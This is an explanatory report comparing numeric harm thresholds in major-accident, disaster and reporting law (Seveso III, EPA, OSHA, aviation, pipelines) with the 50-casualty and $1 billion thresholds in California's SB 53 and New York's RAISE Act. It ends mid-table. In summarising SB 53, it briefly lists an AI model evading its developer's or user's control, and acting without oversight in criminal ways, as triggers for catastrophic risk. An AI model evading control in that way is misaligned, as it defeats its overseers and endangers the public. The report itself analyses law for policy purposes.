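# Numeric severity thresholds in disaster, terrorism-insurance and major-accident law, and their use as precedents for AI law

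## What a severity threshold consists of, and the AI laws that use one

A severity threshold is a number of deaths, injuries, dollars or some other measure of harm at which a legal consequence begins, such as a duty to notify an authority, pay, or stop an activity. Legislators have written such numbers into disaster relief, terrorism insurance and industrial-safety law for decades. Since 2024 they have also written them into bills on artificial intelligence, where the usual figures are now 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in damage. The older laws are useful precedents because officials, insurers and courts have had to apply their numbers to actual explosions, storms and attacks, while the AI figures are too new to have been tested this way.

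A severity threshold has five parts: the quantity the law measures, the number, the event definition (the rule that decides which losses count together as one event), the person who decides whether an event crosses the threshold, and the consequence of crossing it. Public argument tends to focus on the number, which is often the least troublesome part. Suppose a statute imposes a duty when a storm kills more than 50 people. A storm drowns 30 people on Monday and 15 more on Thursday, when a levee fails, and another 10 die of infections over the following month. The toll exceeds 50 only if the infection deaths count and the Monday and Thursday deaths belong to one storm. Whether the duty arises therefore also depends on who has the authority to decide both questions.

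Numerical thresholds serve four purposes. A scope threshold determines, before any accident, who must follow safety rules. A reporting threshold is a level of harm at which someone must notify an authority of an event. A compensation threshold is a level of loss at which public or insurance money becomes available. A prevention trigger is a level of expected harm at which an authority may stop an activity before the harm occurs. Scope thresholds usually use a proxy for potential harm, such as tonnes of a chemical or, in AI law, the amount of computing used to train a model.

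### California's definition, clause by clause

The most important AI law here is California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The act mainly requires developers of the largest AI models ("frontier models") to publish safety plans and report incidents. The plans must address "catastrophic risk", and the definition of that term includes the severity threshold. The summary issued by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) on September 11 contains the final wording.

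The definition opens with a "foreseeable and material risk", so the figures apply to a forecast. A developer must judge whether a model that has hurt nobody could contribute to harm on this scale. The definition gives no probability to go with the 50 people or the 1 billion dollars. Only the word "material" indicates how likely the harm must be, and the definition does not settle whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths is material.

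The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. That covers a model used only by the company's own staff and one stolen from a server before release. The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the sole or main cause. It can therefore count even when the main cause of the deaths is a terrorist who used the model to build a weapon.

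The next element is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. This is most naturally read as counting deaths and serious injuries together and equally, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. At the committee's hearing that day, whose transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener mentioned chatbots that had tried to get children to kill themselves. He called such a case catastrophic for the family and said it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". A case in which one child is the only victim cannot meet the definition of catastrophic risk. The act does separately require a developer to report a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures even one person.

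An incident that harms too few people to meet the threshold can still meet it by causing more than 1 billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property. The two kinds of harm are not combined, so an attack that injures 45 people and destroys 900 million dollars' worth of equipment falls below the threshold, though most people would think it worse than one that meets the threshold by injuring 51 people and damages nothing. Lost share value does not count as property damage, so a market panic that cut a company's market value by 5 billion dollars would not count towards the 1 billion.

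The event definition requires all of this to arise from "a single incident", but the act doesn't define "incident". An explosion is plainly a single incident. It is much harder to say whether a pathogen that spreads for a year is one, or malware that shuts down hospitals in six countries on different days.

Even a single incident with enough victims qualifies only if the model does one of three things:

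- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades the control of its developer or user

A model that gave bad dosing advice to 60 hospital patients, all of whom died, would probably satisfy none of these. The definition also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), and risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The last exclusion restates the causation test for harm that a model does in combination with other software.

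### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had settled its own text. That version used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least 1 billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act follows California closely. It uses the term "catastrophic risk" and sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage. Commentary that gives New York's figure as 100 is probably based on the earlier text.

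The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois with California and New York as states that have enacted frontier-AI oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Illinois S.B. 315 with SB 53, RAISE, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus. That consensus concerns the duty to write and publish a safety framework. States that agree on this duty can still count victims differently, so the Illinois trigger has to be taken from the Illinois text, not inferred from the other states' laws.

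### How the figures got into SB 53

California's first attempt was Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024. It defined "critical harm" partly as mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage, for instance from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. "Mass casualties" had no number attached. The bill also had a residual category for other grave harms of comparable severity, so the 500 million dollars served partly as a yardstick for harms the drafters had not listed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His objections, in the long extract that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced in its July 16 analysis of SB 53, concerned the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models and its lack of an empirical basis. He did not mention the damage figure. (SB 53 contains 500 million dollars too, but there it is annual revenue, a scope threshold that picks out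 the larger developers for heavier duties.)

SB 53 began 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety provisions in the summer, after a working group that Newsom had convened published its report. The definition of catastrophic risk then went through three versions in two months.

| Version of SB 53 | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Event definition |
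|---|---|---|---|
| As amended July 8, 2025 | more than 100 | more than 1 billion dollars in damage to rights in money or property | a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct |
| With the committee's amendments of July 16 | more than 50 | more than 1 billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property | a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct |
| As amended September 5 | more than 50 | more than 1 billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property | a single incident |

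The cut in the threshold from 100 people to 50 dates from July, although comparing the opening summaries of the two committee analyses suggests late summer. The opening pages of the July analysis still describe a threshold of 100 people. The new figure appears on page 32, in the committee's proposed amendments, where the posted copy has lost its strikeout and reads "100 50 people".

Nobody explained why the casualty threshold was halved to 50. The committee gave reasons, some of them pages long, for its amendments on transparency, revenue, incident reporting, audits and penalties. It described the remaining edits, including this one, as "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", which is an odd description of halving a casualty threshold. At the hearing on the same day, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener accepted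 the committee's amendments as a package and then discussed the new revenue test. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, singled out the 24-hour deadline for reporting emergencies. Neither they nor any witness mentioned the new threshold. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin complained that the committee had had about a week to digest the material and that the analysis ran to 53 pages, which may be why nobody discussed the change.

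The nearest thing to a rationale is a passage in the July analysis on "marginal risk", the working group's advice that lawmakers concentrate on dangers beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee said the definition served that end, and that "this high threshold", then 100 people, would capture only the most dire situations. Marginal risk is a decent argument for the list of things the model must do, but it does not yield a number. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the passage with 50 in place of 100 and left out the remark about a high threshold.

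The 1 billion dollar figure is even less well explained. It was in the July 8 text and stayed there, and neither the two analyses nor the two hearings contain a reason for it. The thresholds for who falls under the law are better explained. The July analysis traces the computing threshold to SB 1047 and compares it with the European Union's, which is ten times lower. It also connects the revenue test of 100 million dollars (later 500 million) to a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. The harm figures probably came from New York, but this is a guess. New York's legislature passed RAISE with 100 people and 1 billion dollars, and SB 53 appeared weeks later with almost the same figures. If so, the July amendment moved California away from the figures it had borrowed, and New York later followed.

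Debate focused on the event definition rather than the number. In a letter that the July analysis quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups said it was contradictory to list both a single incident and a "scheme or course of conduct", and that the latter phrase vastly expanded the bill. The September text drops the phrase. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, so the objection seems to have worked. Those amendments came after the number was cut to 50, so they cannot explain that cut.

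The lower number widens the definition, and the deletion of five words narrows it. For slow or repeated harm, the deletion has the larger effect. A single explosion that injures 70 people now meets the definition, though it did not on July 8. A year-long campaign of linked attacks that injures 120 people, never more than 20 at a time, met the definition on July 8 but no longer does unless a court treats the whole campaign as one incident.

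SB 53 has a quantity, a number, an event definition and a set of consequences. The decision-maker is the element that has carried over least well from older law, because no official has the task of finding that an event has crossed the threshold. The developer makes the first judgment, both when it assesses a model in advance and when it considers whether an accident is reportable. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives. The Attorney General can sue a company that fails to make a required report, and a judge might then be the first person outside the company to determine the number of victims. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model" and of the two classes of developer, but this duty does not cover "catastrophic risk", so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion stay the same unless the legislature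 changes them.

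## Limits on the quantity of a dangerous substance

Under chemical-safety law, whether a site must take precautions depends on how much of a dangerous substance it holds. The scope thresholds are weights, called qualifying quantities, which an operator can check against a stock list before any accident. A plant manager only has to find out whether the tanks hold 10 tonnes of chlorine, whereas a developer applying SB 53 has to forecast harm. The regulator predicts how much harm 10 tonnes could do when it sets the threshold, and it does this once for all sites.

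The EU sets its limits in *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The United States has two overlapping rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety standard in 1992 to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its list of substances in 1994 to protect people living nearby. Congress had ordered both in 1990, six years after a leak of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people living near the plant.

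### The two tiers of Seveso III

Part 1 of the directive's Annex I lists categories of hazard, such as flammable gases, and Part 2 names 48 substances or groups of substances. If a substance falls under both parts, the Part 2 figure applies. Most entries have two qualifying quantities. A site that reaches the smaller one is a lower-tier establishment, and a site that reaches the larger one is upper-tier. The quantities are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia.

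The annex's thresholds range from kilograms to thousands of tonnes. A site enters the upper tier if it holds one kilogram of dioxins, weighted by toxicity, or 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate. A site that holds gasoline enters the lower tier only at 2,500 tonnes. Ammonium nitrate has four entries because its tendency to explode depends on its purity and condition. The lower-tier threshold is 5,000 tonnes for one kind of compound fertilizer and 10 tonnes for reject material that a factory has set aside for reworking.

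The limit applies to the largest amount that is, or is likely to be, on the whole site at any one time. This includes substances that the operator could reasonably foresee forming if a process ran out of control, which is how the dioxin at Seveso formed.

The European Union's directive requires every operator in either tier to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, tell the authority what it holds, and write a prevention policy that it reviews at least every five years. The expensive duties fall on upper-tier operators, who must also produce an internal emergency plan and a safety report that analyses possible accident scenarios. For upper-tier sites, public authorities normally write a matching plan for the area outside, and people who could be affected must receive safety information at least every five years without having to ask. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least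 yearly and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the authority schedules visits based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. The upper-tier quantity is also used after an accident, because Annex VI makes a fire, explosion or discharge notifiable if it involves at least 5 percent of that quantity.

A site could stay under every individual figure and still hold a great deal of dangerous material, so the directive has a summation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its qualifying quantity and adds up the results:

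q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

If the total is 1 or more, the site is covered. For example, a plant might hold 20 tonnes of ammonia and 7 tonnes of chlorine, each below its own lower-tier limit. The lower-tier sum is 20/50 + 7/10 = 1.1, so the plant is covered. The upper-tier sum is 20/200 + 7/25 = 0.38, so only the lower-tier duties apply.

The operator calculates this sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and any one of the three sums can bring the site under the directive. Ammonia and chlorine are added together in the health sum because both are toxic when inhaled. A plant with 4 tonnes of hydrogen (limit 5 tonnes) and 200 kilograms of phosgene (limit 300 kilograms) has a sum of 0.8 for physical hazards and 0.67 for health hazards. It stays outside the directive because the rule doesn't add the two sums together.

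An operator may leave a substance out of the calculation if the site holds no more than 2 percent of its qualifying quantity and the substance is located where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine at the lower tier, 2 percent is 200 kilograms. A plant with 49.9 tonnes of ammonia and 180 kilograms of chlorine would score 1.016 if both counted. If the chlorine meets the location condition and is left out, the plant scores 0.998 and is not covered.

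### The American limits for the same two gases

US law calls a qualifying quantity a "threshold quantity". For chlorine and ammonia the American figures are much lower than the European ones.

| Rule | Chlorine | Anhydrous ammonia | Where the quantity counts | Are the two gases added together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III, lower tier | 10 tonnes | 50 tonnes | whole site | yes |
| Seveso III, upper tier | 25 tonnes | 200 tonnes | whole site | yes |
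| OSHA process safety standard | 1,500 lb (0.68 tonnes) | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) | one process | no |
| EPA risk management rule | 2,500 lb (1.1 tonnes) | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) | one process | no |

The plant with 20 tonnes of ammonia and 7 tonnes of chlorine, which only just enters the European regime, would exceed the limits in both American rules several times over if each gas were in a single process. However, neither American rule adds the two gases together. A process with 4 tonnes of ammonia and 600 kilograms of chlorine has 88 percent of OSHA's limit for each gas, so neither rule covers it. Adding the two fractions, as the European rule does, would give 1.76, which is above the European threshold of 1.

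EPA counts the whole weight of a mixture toward the threshold if the mixture itself is flammable enough to meet the listing criteria, according to its *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994). For a toxic mixture, it counts only the weight of the toxic ingredient.

The American rules count the quantity in a "process", which means a set of connected vessels, or separate vessels close enough together that one accident could involve them all. Some commenters wanted EPA to use the total on site or the average annual use, but EPA refused because neither measures how much could escape at once. The scope threshold therefore contains something like an event definition, because the operator has to imagine a single accident and add up what it could release. As a result, two large tanks at opposite ends of a site may count separately, whereas under Seveso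 III they would be counted together.

An operator above EPA's limit must prepare a risk management plan with a hazard assessment, an accident prevention program and an emergency response program.

### How EPA derived its numbers

EPA ranked substances by how dangerous a release would be and then assigned quantities to the ranks. It did not try to calculate a safe amount of chlorine, and could not have done so.

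The method came from an earlier program that helps local authorities plan for chemical emergencies. The Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act*, which proposes the same method for Canada, sets out the arithmetic. The measure of toxicity is the IDLH ("immediately dangerous to life and health"), the highest concentration in air from which a person could escape within 30 minutes without lasting harm or symptoms that would hinder the escape. The measure of volatility, V, is 1 for a gas, since all of it could become airborne. For a liquid, V depends on how fast a spilled pool would evaporate:

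V = 1.6 × (molecular weight)^0.67 / (boiling point in °C + 273)

The ranking factor is IDLH divided by V, so a low score means high danger. Each range of scores has its own quantity.

| Ranking factor | Qualifying quantity |
|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 500 lb |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1,000 lb |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 2,500 lb |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5,000 lb |
| 0.3 to 1 | 10,000 lb |
| 1 to 10 | 15,000 lb |
| 10 or more | 20,000 lb |

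In 1990 the IDLH for chlorine was 30 parts per million, or about 0.087 milligrams per liter. Chlorine is a gas, so its ranking factor is also 0.087, which gives a threshold of 2,500 pounds. For ammonia the IDLH was 500 parts per million, or about 0.35 milligrams per liter, which gives 10,000 pounds. The federal institute that publishes these values lowered them in 1994, to 10 parts per million for chlorine and 300 for ammonia. EPA has kept the thresholds at 2,500 and 10,000 pounds, although the same formula would give 1,000 and 5,000 pounds with the newer values.

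The threshold depends heavily on the volatility term, V. Methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, is far more toxic than ammonia, but it is a liquid that boils at 39°C, so its V is only about 0.08 and its ranking factor is near 0.6. That puts it in the same 10,000-pound band as ammonia. Seveso III applies its upper tier at 150 kilograms, one-thirtieth of that amount, and OSHA's limit is 250 pounds. The formula assumes that the liquid evaporates from a pool on flat ground, but at Bhopal water got into the tank and the heat of the reaction drove the contents out as vapor.

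EPA ranks the substances using measurements, but it chose the number of pounds for each rank more for convenience. The lowest quantity is 500 pounds because that is about what a drum holds, and the highest is 20,000 pounds because that is a typical handling quantity. In the earlier planning program, the quantities in between followed standard container sizes. EPA says the method measures relative concern, not absolute risk.

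EPA's proposed rule set its highest limit at 10,000 pounds. This left EPA's limits below OSHA's for 15 substances, and companies objected that workers are closer and so face more immediate danger than the public. EPA declined to copy OSHA's figures because the Clean Air Act required it to justify its limits using factors that OSHA had not had to consider. But it then raised the highest limit to 20,000 pounds and raised the limits for many substances, which left only methyl chloride with a lower limit than under OSHA's rule.

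Flammable substances all have the same limit, 10,000 pounds, and its rationale is more physical. EPA judged that the worst danger to the public was a vapor cloud explosion, in which escaped gas mixes with air and ignites. Past accidents suggested that such explosions are unlikely in clouds of less than 10,000 pounds. EPA also calculated that detonating that amount could kill people 100 meters away. It considered the limit cautious, because a leak of 10,000 pounds would probably put less than that into the cloud. The figure also matched OSHA's, and using a single limit meant that EPA did not have to set a separate one for each of about 60 gases and liquids.

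For explosives EPA asked how much would produce a blast pressure of 3 pounds per square inch at 100 meters, enough to damage buildings seriously and turn glass and debris into deadly projectiles. The distance a blast reaches grows with the cube root of the weight, so doubling the distance takes eight times as much explosive. The answer was 5,000 pounds. (EPA took explosives off the list in 1998.)

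The other regimes set their numbers differently. According to the Government of Canada, OSHA modeled how a cloud of gas would spread over an hour in average weather, but did not specify the concentrations it used. EPA also considered modeling, and found that changing the weather from moderate to extreme changed the result about a hundredfold. National authorities negotiated the figures in Seveso II, the 1996 directive that Seveso III replaced. Chlorine's thresholds of 10 and 25 tonnes have not changed since then, but the lower-tier threshold for a group of carcinogens rose from 1 kilogram to 500. I would trust EPA's ranking of substances more than Europe's, but neither list shows that any particular number is right.

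### Reactive chemicals and stock just under the limit

EPA's ranking factor does not account for chemicals that are fairly harmless until they meet water, heat or another chemical. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, counted 167 serious accidents involving such reactions between 1980 and 2001, which killed 108 people. More than half involved substances that neither American rule covers. Ammonium nitrate is still on neither rule's list, although it exploded at a fertilizer storage site in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people.

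Seveso III has better coverage on paper, with entries for ammonium nitrate, self-reactive substances and substances that react violently with water. But its lower-tier threshold for ordinary fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate is 1,250 tonnes, about 25 times the roughly 50 tons held at the store in Texas. A site can therefore be dangerous while holding far too little of a listed substance to reach the threshold.

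EPA said in 1994 that no list could include every dangerous substance in every circumstance, and that it didn't need to. The Clean Air Act also imposes a general duty on anyone who handles an extremely hazardous substance to identify the dangers, run a safe facility and limit the effects of a release. This duty applies to any quantity, and to substances that aren't on the list. It is a weaker safeguard than the program that applies above the quantity limit, because it doesn't require a site to send a risk management plan to anyone. EPA also rejected a request to disregard accidents caused by chemical reactions when it decides what to list, and pointed out that Bhopal was such an accident.

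The general duty is also the main answer to the complaint about sites that keep their stock just under the limit. EPA's detailed program covers a plant with 2,600 pounds of chlorine in a desert but not one with 2,400 pounds beside a school. Commenters asked EPA to adjust the limits for population density, sensitive ecosystems and safety equipment. EPA replied that this was unworkable nationally for chemicals as common as chlorine and ammonia, and that a chemical's intrinsic hazard remains wherever it is. The operator considers local conditions later, when it assesses its hazards and plans for them.

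A plant that gets under the limit by cutting its chlorine stock from 10,000 pounds to 2,400 avoids the paperwork, but it also has 7,600 pounds less to release. A plant that keeps the same total and splits it between processes or substances is more troubling. EPA partly prevents this by counting vessels that could fail together as one process. Seveso III goes further by counting quantities across the whole site and adding up different substances.

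Recent rules in the United States have changed the duties of covered sites without changing which sites are covered. EPA tightened those duties in March 2024 with its Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention rule. In February 2026 it proposed to undo parts of that rule, arguing that they duplicated other requirements and had diverged from OSHA's standard, and estimated the savings at roughly $235 to $240 million a year. The limits for chlorine and ammonia have not changed since 1994, though the Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its list at least every five years. Congress made one of the larger changes in scope with a 1999 law. Although a tank of propane is equally explosive however a site uses or sells it, the law, EPA notes, removed flammable fuels that a site burns itself or sells at retail but kept those it uses as a raw material or sells wholesale.

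### Training compute as a qualifying quantity

AI laws already set similar quantity limits, measured in the computing operations used to train a model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. As with a limit in tonnes of chlorine, nobody has to forecast deaths to apply these thresholds, and a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Both laws apply the threshold to each model separately, much as the American chemical rules apply theirs to each process, so two models at 60 percent of the threshold are not added together.

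Capable models no longer need to reach the compute limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that the total includes the later stages of training, and called the news very bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. But the models trained with less than 10^26 operations would still fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are.

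Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test using a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model tested could finish it without a budget of at least 30 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how many tokens its user allows.

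One alternative is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss would therefore not account for some of what makes a model dangerous, though it would account for better algorithms in the first stage.

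Quantity limits for chemicals are only partly a precedent for AI, because compute is a worse measure of hazard than mass and toxicity. A fixed weight of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1994, but a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model as training methods improve. A plant that stays under its limit has less gas to release, whereas a developer that stays under a compute limit by using better methods may still have an equally capable model. Compute is still useful as a first screen that is easy to apply, provided that someone has the power to lower the limit and that a second test, based on measured capabilities, can bring in models below it. AI legislators could also adopt the general duty, so that a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not escape every obligation because it falls below the compute limit.

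## Injury and damage levels that make an accident reportable

Reporting thresholds, unlike qualifying quantities, apply only after an accident, and they are low. Under most of the laws below, a single death makes an accident reportable, and a single injury often does too, because the authorities collect reports mainly to learn how accidents happen.

### The European list

Under Seveso III, EU member states must notify the European Commission of major accidents. In Annex VI the European Union lists the criteria, and a major accident that meets any one of them is notifiable:

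- a fire, explosion or discharge involving at least 5 percent of the upper-tier qualifying quantity
- one death
- six people on the site injured and in hospital for at least 24 hours, or one person outside it in hospital for that long
- a home outside the site left damaged and unusable
- evacuation or confinement for more than 2 hours, if the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500
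- loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service for more than 2 hours, if the same calculation gives at least 1,000
- long-term damage to 0.5 hectares of protected habitat or 10 hectares of ordinary habitat or farmland
- significant or long-term damage to 10 kilometers of river or canal, 1 hectare of lake, or 2 hectares of delta, coastline or open sea
- significant damage to 1 hectare of groundwater
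- property damage of at least 2 million euros on the site or 500,000 euros outside it
- effects in another country, if the accident directly involves a dangerous substance

The thresholds are lower for harm outside the site. An accident is reportable if it puts one neighbor or six workers in hospital for a day, and the property damage threshold is a quarter as high outside the site as inside.

The person-hours criterion multiplies the number of people evacuated or confined by the hours this lasts. Confining 200 people for 2.5 hours reaches 500 person-hours, and so does confining 50 people for 10 hours. But an evacuation of 10,000 people that ends after 90 minutes does not count, because an evacuation or confinement must last more than 2 hours.

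A leak that meets the 5 percent criterion is notifiable even if it causes no harm. The threshold is 1.25 tonnes for chlorine and 7.5 kilograms for methyl isocyanate.

A separate clause covers accidents and near misses that meet none of the numeric thresholds but are of "particular technical interest" for preventing accidents. Member states "should" report these, and each state decides which ones qualify.

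The latest count is in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022. The Commission's database held 87 published events for those years, from a population of about 11,000 sites. Sixty-two of the events were major accidents, 24 were near misses and one was an "other" event. The Commission concludes that there were 22 major accidents a year, down from an average of just under 30 since 2005. However, about 22 a year is the average for all 87 events. The 62 major accidents average 15.5 a year.

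Even the lower rate is provisional. The database had 24 major accidents for 2021 and 6 for 2022. The Commission notes that reports can arrive two years after the event, so the drop is probably mostly due to late reporting.

Only 21 of the reported events involved a death. The most common grounds for notification were the quantity of the substance, the lessons the accident offered and damage to property. Thirty-five accidents reached the 2 million euro damage threshold. If death had been the directive's only criterion, about three-quarters of these events would not have been reportable.

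### Serious injury and substantial damage in aviation

American aviation law has the most detailed definition of an injury. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), in the text current to October 2026, defines an accident as an occurrence between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or suffers serious injury, or in which the aircraft receives substantial damage. A "serious injury" is one that does any of the following:

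- requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within 7 days of the injury
- breaks a bone, other than a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose
- causes severe bleeding, or damage to a nerve, muscle or tendon
- involves an internal organ
- involves second- or third-degree burns, or any burns over more than 5 percent of the body

A broken wrist therefore counts as a serious injury even if the passenger goes home the same evening, but heavy bruising that keeps a passenger in hospital for 40 hours does not. Most of the criteria depend on a diagnosis, which a doctor can usually make on the first day, so an operator doesn't have to wait to see how long everyone stays in hospital.

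"Substantial damage" has no dollar threshold. It means damage or failure that adversely affects the aircraft's structural strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally require major repair or replacement of the affected part. The definition excludes the failure of a single engine, dented skin, and damage to tires, brakes, flaps or wingtips. An airline can therefore lose an engine worth millions of dollars without meeting the definition, while a crack in a load-bearing part can meet it even if it costs less to repair.

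In January 2024 a panel filling an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight near Portland, Oregon, and the cabin lost pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, recorded eight injuries, all minor. It also reported substantial damage to the aircraft, which is enough to make an event an accident even when, as here, the injuries alone would not.

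Operators must also immediately notify the board of certain incidents that may involve no injury or damage, such as an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, or an airliner landing on a taxiway. The only monetary threshold on the list is 25,000 dollars of damage to property other than the aircraft.

### Money figures and how they change

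Other industries rely more on repair costs.

| Type of accident | Property damage that makes it reportable | Adjustment for rising prices |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | $12,600 in 2026 | yearly, using wages and equipment prices |
| Ships and offshore platforms | more than $75,000 | occasional new rules |
| Gas pipelines | $149,700 in April 2026 | yearly, using consumer prices |
| Hazardous-liquid pipelines | $50,000 in April 2026 | none, though the regulator has proposed it |
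| Chemical releases | $1,000,000 | none |
| Seveso III sites | €2 million on site, €500,000 outside | none |

The rail formula is the most elaborate. In the Federal Railroad Administration's *Monetary Threshold for Reporting Rail Equipment Accidents/Incidents for Calendar Year 2018* (2018) it reads:

new threshold = old threshold × [1 + 0.4 × (W2 − W1)/W1 + 0.6 × (E2 − E1)/100]

W1 and W2 are the old and new hourly wages of railroad maintenance workers, and E1 and E2 are the old and new values of a price index for railroad equipment. Dividing the equipment term by 100 instead of by E1 exaggerates price changes once the index is well above 100. The agency revised its method in December 2020 but still uses wages and equipment prices as inputs. For 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Monetary Threshold Notice* (2025), the average wage rose from $39.11 to $40.98, the equipment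 index rose only from 216.17 to 216.37, and the threshold rose by $200.

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) uses a simpler formula for gas pipelines. It adjusts the old figure in proportion to the change in the consumer price index between the year on which that figure was based and the latest full year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline* still lists the 2021 figure of $122,000 and refers readers to the agency's website for later ones. The choice of index affects how fast a threshold rises, since the gas figure rose by 23 percent in about five years, while the rail figure rose by 18 percent between 2018 and 2026.

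For pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids, PHMSA sets a fixed reporting threshold of $50,000 in damage. *Pipeline Safety* (2026), a proposal PHMSA issued in April, would raise the threshold to $149,700 and index it to inflation. The Pipeline Safety Trust and the Environmental Defense Fund had objected to an earlier version, saying that fewer reports would make the database less useful for spotting trends. PHMSA answered that a fixed threshold already distorts trends, since inflation makes smaller accidents reportable each year.

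PHMSA's argument is stronger, at least for liquids, because any fire or explosion, any death or hospitalization, and most spills of five gallons or more are reportable regardless of cost. The agency estimates that the change would remove about five of the more than 370 reports a year, and that the average spill in those cases was under four gallons.

Damage thresholds for reporting marine accidents are changed rarely and by large amounts. The Coast Guard chose $25,000 around 1980, reasoning that higher repair costs indicate a more serious casualty, and did not change it until 2018. Consumer prices had by then risen to about 2.9 times their earlier level, which gives about $72,800, and the agency set the threshold at $75,000. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Marine Casualty Reporting on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) extended that figure to fixed offshore platforms from July 30, 2026. The figure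 was based on 2016 prices, so it was ten years out of date when it took effect for platforms.

A monetary threshold also needs a rule about which costs count. The marine rule, as republished by CustomsMobile, includes the labor and materials needed to restore the property but excludes salvage, cleaning and drydocking. PHMSA excludes the value of escaped gas and now proposes to exclude the cost of digging up undamaged pavement to reach a broken pipe.

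The Chemical Safety Board's damage threshold of 1 million dollars is by far the highest in the American rules. The board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020) calls this figure a "middle-ground marker". The board had considered 50,000 dollars, which the American Chemistry Council suggested, an industry standard that starts at 100,000 dollars, and EPA data showing average on-site damage of about 1.35 million dollars per accident. Nearly all its published investigations had involved a death or serious injury, so a low damage threshold would mostly have produced reports that the board would not follow up.

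Several commenters asked the board to index the figure. The board refused because indexing would complicate what it wanted to be a bright line, but said it would revisit the amount periodically. The board's reason for refusing is weak, because the railroad agency publishes one new number a year and a railroad only has to look it up. If the chemical figure had risen at the same rate as the gas pipeline figure since 2021, it would now be about $1.23 million.

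### One accident under several rules

Whether an accident is reportable can depend on where it happens. An example is an explosion that puts two workers in hospital for 30 hours and causes $900,000 of damage to the operator's own property, but kills nobody and causes no fractures, burns or organ damage.

| Place | Injuries | Damage | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III site | too few, since six are needed | too little | no, unless it meets another criterion |
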